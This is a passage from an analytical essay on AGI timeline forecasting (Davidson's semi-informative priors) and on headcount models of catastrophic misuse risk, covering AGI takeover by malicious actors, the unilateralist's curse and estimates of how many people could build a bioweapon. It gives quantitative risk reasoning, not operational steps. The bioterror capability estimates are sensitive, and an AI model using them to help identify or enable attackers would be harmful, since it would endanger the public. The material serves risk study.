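40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 8.0%.

There are 2.5 times as many future trials as before, but the forecast less than doubles because there are also more past failures.

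The forecast also depends on the reference class of research fields used to set the typical growth rate at 4.3%. Some individual fields grew by as much as 8.6% a year. If that is the typical rate, growth of 11% is less unusual, and the forecast falls to 5.1%.

### Narrow and broad counts of researchers

None of Davidson's sources measured the growth in AI researchers directly. Attendance at the largest conferences rose by 21% a year from 2011 to 2018. OECD data showed AI publications growing by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019, but by only 3% a year in the last ten years. The preferred estimate of 11% a year came from a count of peer-reviewed papers over two decades. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 at different growth rates. In the table, f is the first-trial probability for a calendar year.

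| How trials are counted | f = 1/1,000 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
| Researchers grow 3% a year | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Researchers grow 7% a year | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| Researchers grow 11% a year | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| Researchers grow 16% a year | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| Researchers grow 21% a year | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

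Because a trial is a percentage increase, the size of the workforce again cancels out. Davidson supposed that there were ten AI researchers in 1956. Growth from ten to Element AI's count of 22,400 conference authors implies 13% a year, and growth to Tencent's count of 200,000 people in industry implies 17%. The second count is nine times the first, but with f = 1/300 the forecast rises only from 8.7% to 10%.

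Even that difference may be an artefact, because a definition broad enough to include 200,000 people in 2017 would probably have included more than ten in 1956. If it had included 90, the two growth rates would be almost the same.

### Combining the estimates

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. This required estimating how much additional computation is worth a given increase in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold over seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. Total researcher-years roughly doubled over the same period, so one doubling of research seemed to be worth at least five doublings of computation. Davidson averaged the resulting forecast with others based on the computing power of the brain.

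| Chance of AGI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036, calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| By 2036, researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| By 2036, computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| By 2036, combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| By 2100, combined | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The central combined estimate starts with a weight of 30% on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible. Davidson then adjusted the weights according to how well each option had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020. For example, if two options had equal weight and gave that outcome probabilities of 50% and 25%, their weights would become 67% and 33%.

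The low and high estimates each combine several inputs that all push in one direction, rather than marking the ends of a statistical confidence interval. The high estimate uses f = 1/100, researcher growth of 16% a year and mostly a start date around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. A late start matters more when f is high, because it removes decades of failures that would otherwise have lowered the forecast.

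### Objections and replies

Epoch AI calls the constant chance of success per trial "somewhat dubious". Researchers build on earlier work, so AGI was surely more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson answered this objection in his report and at greater length in a reply to two reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. In an alternative model, AGI requires completing several independent tasks. If the chance of AGI within the first 100 years is kept at 25%, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with 100 tasks, because the model moves probability from the earliest years to later ones.

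This reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many tasks remain. If three independent tasks have all remained unsolved despite work on them since 1956, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is only 0.8%, even with Laplace's very optimistic f of 1/2. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can identify the missing pieces of AGI and show that progress on one is little evidence of progress on the others.

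Another academic reviewer objected to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about its bias would both give heads a probability of one half, although one knows much more about the coin. The range and weighted inputs in the report partly address this, but Davidson chose the weights by intuition. Davidson also wrote that only the first digit of each result is meaningful.

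The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasted papers that state their assumptions at the start with those that scatter them throughout. His complaint has some merit here, because the report's summary omits the 4.3% growth rate, which strongly affects the researcher-based forecast.

Epoch AI also stresses that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference, and Davidson agrees. Reviewers proposed alternatives such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality or turning lead into gold, the latter of which would suggest a much lower f. Davidson responds that AGI is the central aim of a well-funded field, that most experts consider it feasible, and that the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible. Giving a 20% initial weight to AGI being impossible would lower the calendar-year forecast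 only from 4.2% to 3.2%.

### What has changed since 2021

The 8% estimate is as of the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%.

We can do the same with the simpler versions. If there is still no AGI at the end of 2026, ten years remain, and the calendar-year forecast with f = 1/300 is 10/379, or 2.6%. The researcher-year forecast depends on workforce growth from 2020 to 2036. With constant growth of 11% a year, it is 5%. At 3%, close to the recent growth in American doctorates relevant to AI software, it is 3%. At 26%, the growth in papers accepted at NeurIPS, it is 9%, though part of that growth came from a higher acceptance rate.

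The computation used to train leading models has grown much faster than Davidson assumed. The central estimate assumed a $1 billion training run in 2036 and a hundredfold fall in the price of computation, which together would allow about 22,000 times the computation used for GPT-3. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI has since estimated for leading language models, developers would have reached that level around the middle of 2026, ten years early. The conservative assumption of a $100 million run in 2036 was out of date by 2025.

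Faster growth doesn't necessarily raise the forecast, because every increase that has not produced AGI counts as a failure. If five doublings of computation count as much as one doubling of research, the $1 billion assumption gave a forecast in 2021 of about 9%. If computation has now reached the level assumed and rises another thousandfold by 2036, the new forecast is about 6%.

Most of these forecasts have therefore fallen while AI improved enormously. By design, the person in isolation learns only that more trials have failed. A forecaster who knows that AI now writes most of Google DeepMind's production code has evidence of a kind Davidson deliberately left out. Even in 2021, Davidson noted that expert surveys and a colleague's estimate of the computing power AGI would need both gave higher probabilities.

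Davidson's later work points to much earlier dates than his 2021 forecast, which gave a central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. In the later work, he used an economic model of AI development to estimate that AI will be able to do about a fifth of all cognitive work by around 2036 and all of it by 2040.

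## From the size of the pool to the chance that one member acts

Davidson's method defines a trial as a percentage increase in research effort, so the size of the AI workforce largely cancels out. But a forecaster estimating misuse needs a headcount as well as a rate, because if one person with the ability is enough to cause a disaster, every additional person with it adds to the risk.

The headcount would matter most if very many people could build dangerous AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Asya Bergal described this case in *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), a short essay for the research group AI Impacts. Bergal thought it more likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if software limits progress more than computing power does, if individuals' access to computing power grows quickly, and if organisations can't keep their software secret for long. In a variant,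 safe AGI comes first but can't protect people from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards.

The evidence on these conditions is mixed. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier, but nearly everyone still lacks the computing power to train a frontier model. Bergal's scenario fits today's frontier less well than it fits a future in which training a model to a fixed, dangerous level of ability has become cheap.

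One reader of Bergal's essay objected that the pool would never get so large, because a few people would be able to build AGI before many could, and one of those few probably would. Another reader replied that perhaps only 1 in 100 of those able to build unaligned AGI (AGI that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended) would do so, because of laws or widespread awareness of the danger. About 100 actors would then need to be able to build it before one did. A third reader doubted the figure of 1 in 100, having met two people who considered building AGI an important goal, one of whom was "prepared to walk over bodies" for it. Two people who already want to build AGI are poor evidence about everyone who could, as that reader partly acknowledged.

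The chance that each able actor goes ahead affects how large the pool is likely to grow before someone acts. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability that at least one actor has gone ahead passes 50% at 69 actors. A pool of half a million could form before anyone acted only if the chance were far lower, or if many people gained the ability at once, for example through a leak when computing power was plentiful.

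### The chance that at least one person acts

Suppose each of N people has a chance p of misusing the ability over some period, and that they act independently. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table uses an invented p of one in a million. The pool of 519,000 is CSET's count of Americans who develop AI, and 8 million is a little below the worldwide figure that LinkedIn's data imply.

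| People in the pool | Expected number who act | Chance that at least one acts | Same chance over ten such periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 519,000 | 0.5 | 40% | 99.4% |
| 8 million | 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

For small pools, the chance is roughly N × p, so doubling the pool roughly doubles the risk. For large pools, the chance approaches certainty, and further growth barely changes it. The last column shows why p needs a stated period, since a rate of one in a million per year gives a very different forecast from one in a million per decade.

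### Why the formula promises too much

Nobody has measured p, so the results are less precise than they look. No one has built AGI, so there are no past cases of misuse to count, and a forecaster has to use a rate from some other group, such as murderers or terrorists.

If p were estimated from the pool itself, the pool's size would cancel out, as it did in the forecast of new developers. The table's three rows differ so much only because they all use the same borrowed rate.

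Uncertainty about p also lowers the result for large pools, so using a single best guess for p overstates the risk from them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that p is one in 100,000 and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. The average is still one in a million. But the chance that somebody acts is now only about 10% for both 519,000 people and 8 million, because there is a 90% chance that neither pool contains anyone who would act. For 1,000 people, the chance remains about 0.1%.

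People also differ in how much risk they pose. If 1,000 specialists account for all the risk in a pool of 519,000, a looser filter that adds millions of harmless people doesn't change the total risk, although the formula with a constant p would show it rising steeply. Organisations and states can differ just as much. Of the eight countries that American analysts in 1963 thought could build a nuclear bomb, five never did.

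Finally, the formula assumes that each person can act alone, but training a leading model usually takes a team. GPT-3 had a core team of about 25. If each member of such a team had a 10% chance of refusing and stopping a dangerous project, the same formula gives a 93% chance (1 − 0.9^25) that at least one would do so. This protection is weaker if a leader recruits like-minded people or hides the purpose of the work, and it is absent when someone adapts an open-weight model at home. N should therefore be the number of organisations for training frontier models and the number of people for adapting existing ones.

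### Eight billion people or a few hundred

An exchange on the internet forum LessWrong shows how much a risk estimate depends on who is counted. The post that began it, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, is about people like mass shooters, who will sacrifice a lot to hurt others. It assumes that AGI, once built, would become powerful very quickly. A malicious person could then take over the world if three conditions held: such people exist, at least one of them obtains the code, and at least one who obtains it uses it successfully. The author gave each condition a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1 in 8.

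The author started from the whole world population when considering whether such a person exists. It would be hard to show that none of the eight billion people alive is sufficiently motivated.

A commenter agreed that many people might act malevolently if they had AGI, and suggested 1% of the population, the estimated share of psychopaths, but said nearly all of them would have no realistic way to get it. The commenter, who had some connections in the field, imagined becoming a trusted ally of Elon Musk and then betraying him. The commenter put the chance of meeting Musk at 1%, of winning his trust at 0.5%, of Musk being first to AGI at 2%, and of the betrayal succeeding at 5%, which multiply to 1 in 20 million. The commenter concluded that there were perhaps "a few hundred" people worth considering.

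Neither starting point is enough to give an estimate. Multiplying 1 in 20 million by the 80 million people who make up 1% of humanity gives four expected successes, which is absurd. Most of those people are worse placed than the commenter. Their chances also aren't independent, since Musk can have only so many trusted allies, and they would all fail if another company got there first.

Yet a small pool doesn't guarantee a small risk. Take 300 people with realistic access, assume that 1% are malevolent, and give each of those a 50% chance of success, the commenter's upper guess for someone on the core development team. The chance that at least one succeeds is

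1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)^300 = 78%.

Narrowing the pool removed nearly eight billion people, but those who remain are far more able to act. The result now depends on the assumption that 1% of them are malevolent. The post questions that figure because psychopaths tend to be selfish rather than eager to cause suffering. If only 1 in 10,000 of the 300 were malevolent, the chance that one of them acts would fall to 1.5%.

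A third participant argued that people determined to cause as much suffering as possible are too rare to worry about. Such people would already have much more effective options than a mass shooting, yet we don't see terrorists or killers using them. Another commenter cited a study for the US Department of Justice, which found that mass shooters typically have a violent and traumatic past, a recent crisis and easy access to guns. Hardly any have an abstract wish to maximise harm.

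The author accepted the point about mass shooters but replied that history contains almost no data on individuals able to destroy the world, because hardly anyone has had the opportunity. This is true, but the record still puts an upper limit on p. Suppose a billion people had the means to kill far more people than any mass shooter has, and none tried in ten years. The true rate of attempts would very probably be below three in a billion per decade. If the 300 people with access resembled that billion, the chance that any of them would try in a decade would be less than one in a million.

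The terrorism argument is therefore the strongest of the three when applied to people who want mass death. It is much weaker when applied to people who want power or money, because AGI might give them those things and a bomb would not.

### The unilateralist's curse

A disaster doesn't require malice either. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but judge independently whether a project is a good idea. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic person decides. One example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a couple of dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859 and reportedly said a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not.

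In their model, a project has a true value V, which is negative if it would do harm. Each agent estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The chance that one agent wrongly approves a harmful project is

p = 1 − F(−V),

where F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. With N agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table assumes normally distributed errors and measures harm in standard deviations of the error.

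| Agents able to act | Project with a value of −1 | Project with a value of −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 87% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

Honest mistakes can be far more common than malice, so a much smaller pool is enough to make a mistake likely. For a mildly harmful project, the 12 developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP would already be too many. For a plainly disastrous project, the risk is fairly low with 12 careful developers but not with 1,000.

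These figures assume that the errors are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from each other, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, the chance that at least one of them pursues the mildly harmful project would stay at 16% however many developers there were. For 12 developers, the chance is presumably between 16% and 87%.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, another LessWrong post, points out that the result also depends on agents following their own judgement. A more careful agent would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else goes ahead, and that the others' restraint is a sign that the project is bad. In the post's example, 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether they should publish a risky paper. If they follow their own impressions, a harmful paper has a 99% chance of being published.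 In the equilibrium the post derives, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time, and that chance falls to 43%. It stays close to 43% even with thousands of people.

Such caution means that in 18% of cases nobody would publish a paper that was worth publishing. A majority vote errs less than 2% of the time in either direction.

Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend that agents share their information, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. They acknowledge that such a rule might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and that dissenters have often been right. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. *The Unilateralist's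 "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the dissenters' side.

The model probably underestimates the chance that an AI company will act. It assumes that agents care only about the common good, but the first company to build a profitable system benefits even if the world loses. If other companies hold back, they leave the whole market to any company that doesn't, so their restraint gives it less reason to hold back too.

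### Headcounts in biology

Biosecurity researchers have used headcounts in the same way, and have gone further in testing them. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in an interview that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people who can use it grows thousands or millions of times larger, and so does the chance that it includes someone who wants to kill everyone. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes the argument as part of a series that criticises such estimates.

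John Sotos put the idea into a model of how long technological civilisations last, on Earth or elsewhere, in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). It has two inputs: E, the number of people able to end civilisation, and P, the chance per year that any one of them does. The expected number of such acts per year is E × P, so a civilisation has a 50% chance of lasting

0.69 ÷ (E × P) years.

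Sotos took E from PubMed, an index of biomedical research that lists about 1.56 million authors, roughly 180,000 of whom have five or more papers. For a civilisation to have an even chance of lasting a century, P would have to be about 1 in 26 million with the smaller count and 1 in 225 million with the larger. Sotos cautions that the model gives everyone the same P and assumes that people act independently. Writing biomedical papers is also a very loose proxy for being able to end civilisation, which presumably no author can do today.

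The biologist Kevin Esvelt used a stricter filter in testimony to the US Congress. Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, started from the two million people worldwide who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or a related field over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant laboratory training and that one in twenty of those had enough skill to assemble a virus:

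2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000.

Only the two million comes from data. If both fractions were one in ten, the answer would be 20,000, and if both were one in forty, it would be 1,250. Esvelt added that the number of capable technicians and students might be comparable. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he put the number of people able to assemble an influenza virus at 30,000 or more. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, his report on preparing for pandemics, he expected that tens of thousands of people would be able to cause one within a decade.

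Specialists disagree even more widely about the filters. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, reports two estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND started with about 100,000 academics and doctoral students and estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 were capable. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, started with a larger group of 400,000 to 700,000 but estimated that only 40 to 70 were. Montague assumed that one person in ten had the necessary knowledge, one laboratory in ten had the equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised and unnoticed for long enough.

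Those fractions may be related. If everyone with the knowledge worked in a well-equipped laboratory, Montague's result would be ten times higher but still far below Sharkey's. Sharkey's academic estimate doesn't include the requirement to work unnoticed, which resembles the problem of a team member who objects.

The GovAI report *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives each group of people its own rate. The table uses the report's central estimates for a world without further help from AI.

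| Group | People with enough money | Able to make a virus | Attempts per million able people a year | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory training | 150,000 | 20,000 | 0.3 | 0.006 |
| Graduates in science and technology | 20 million | 66,000 | 0.03 | 0.002 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 66,000 | 0.01 | 0.0007 |

The biologists are only 13% of the able people but account for 70% of the expected attempts. A total headcount mostly counts people who contribute little of the risk. (Multiplying the central estimates gives about 150,000 able people. Righetti's simulation, which varies every input, gives 89,000, with a 90% interval of 23,000 to 405,000.)

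The same pattern appears in a scenario where AI systems teach laboratory skills and help with planning. The number of able people rises elevenfold, to 981,000, but the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newcomers belong to groups with low rates, even though Righetti assumed AI would double those rates.

The rates are the weakest part of the calculation. For science graduates, Righetti estimated about 0.01 attempts per million people a year from known cases of terrorists who might have chosen such a weapon, and about 0.1 from attempts to assassinate US presidents. An estimate based on extreme beliefs was as low as 0.00002, and some forecasters in a survey gave rates as high as 100. The highest of these rates is five million times the lowest, whereas the headcount is uncertain by a factor of 18.

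The historical record supports a low estimate. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine each year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. The specialists Olvera interviewed attribute this partly to the difficulty of carrying out an attack and partly to weak motive, because an attacker cannot time or aim a virus and people who want to do harm usually prefer weapons they can control.

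But public records miss plots that police stopped early or plotters abandoned. Known cases involving the poison ricin suggest about 0.3 attempts a year in the United States, while some experts told Righetti that the true number was above ten. Government agencies with access to unpublished cases could narrow the range, but counting biologists more carefully would not.
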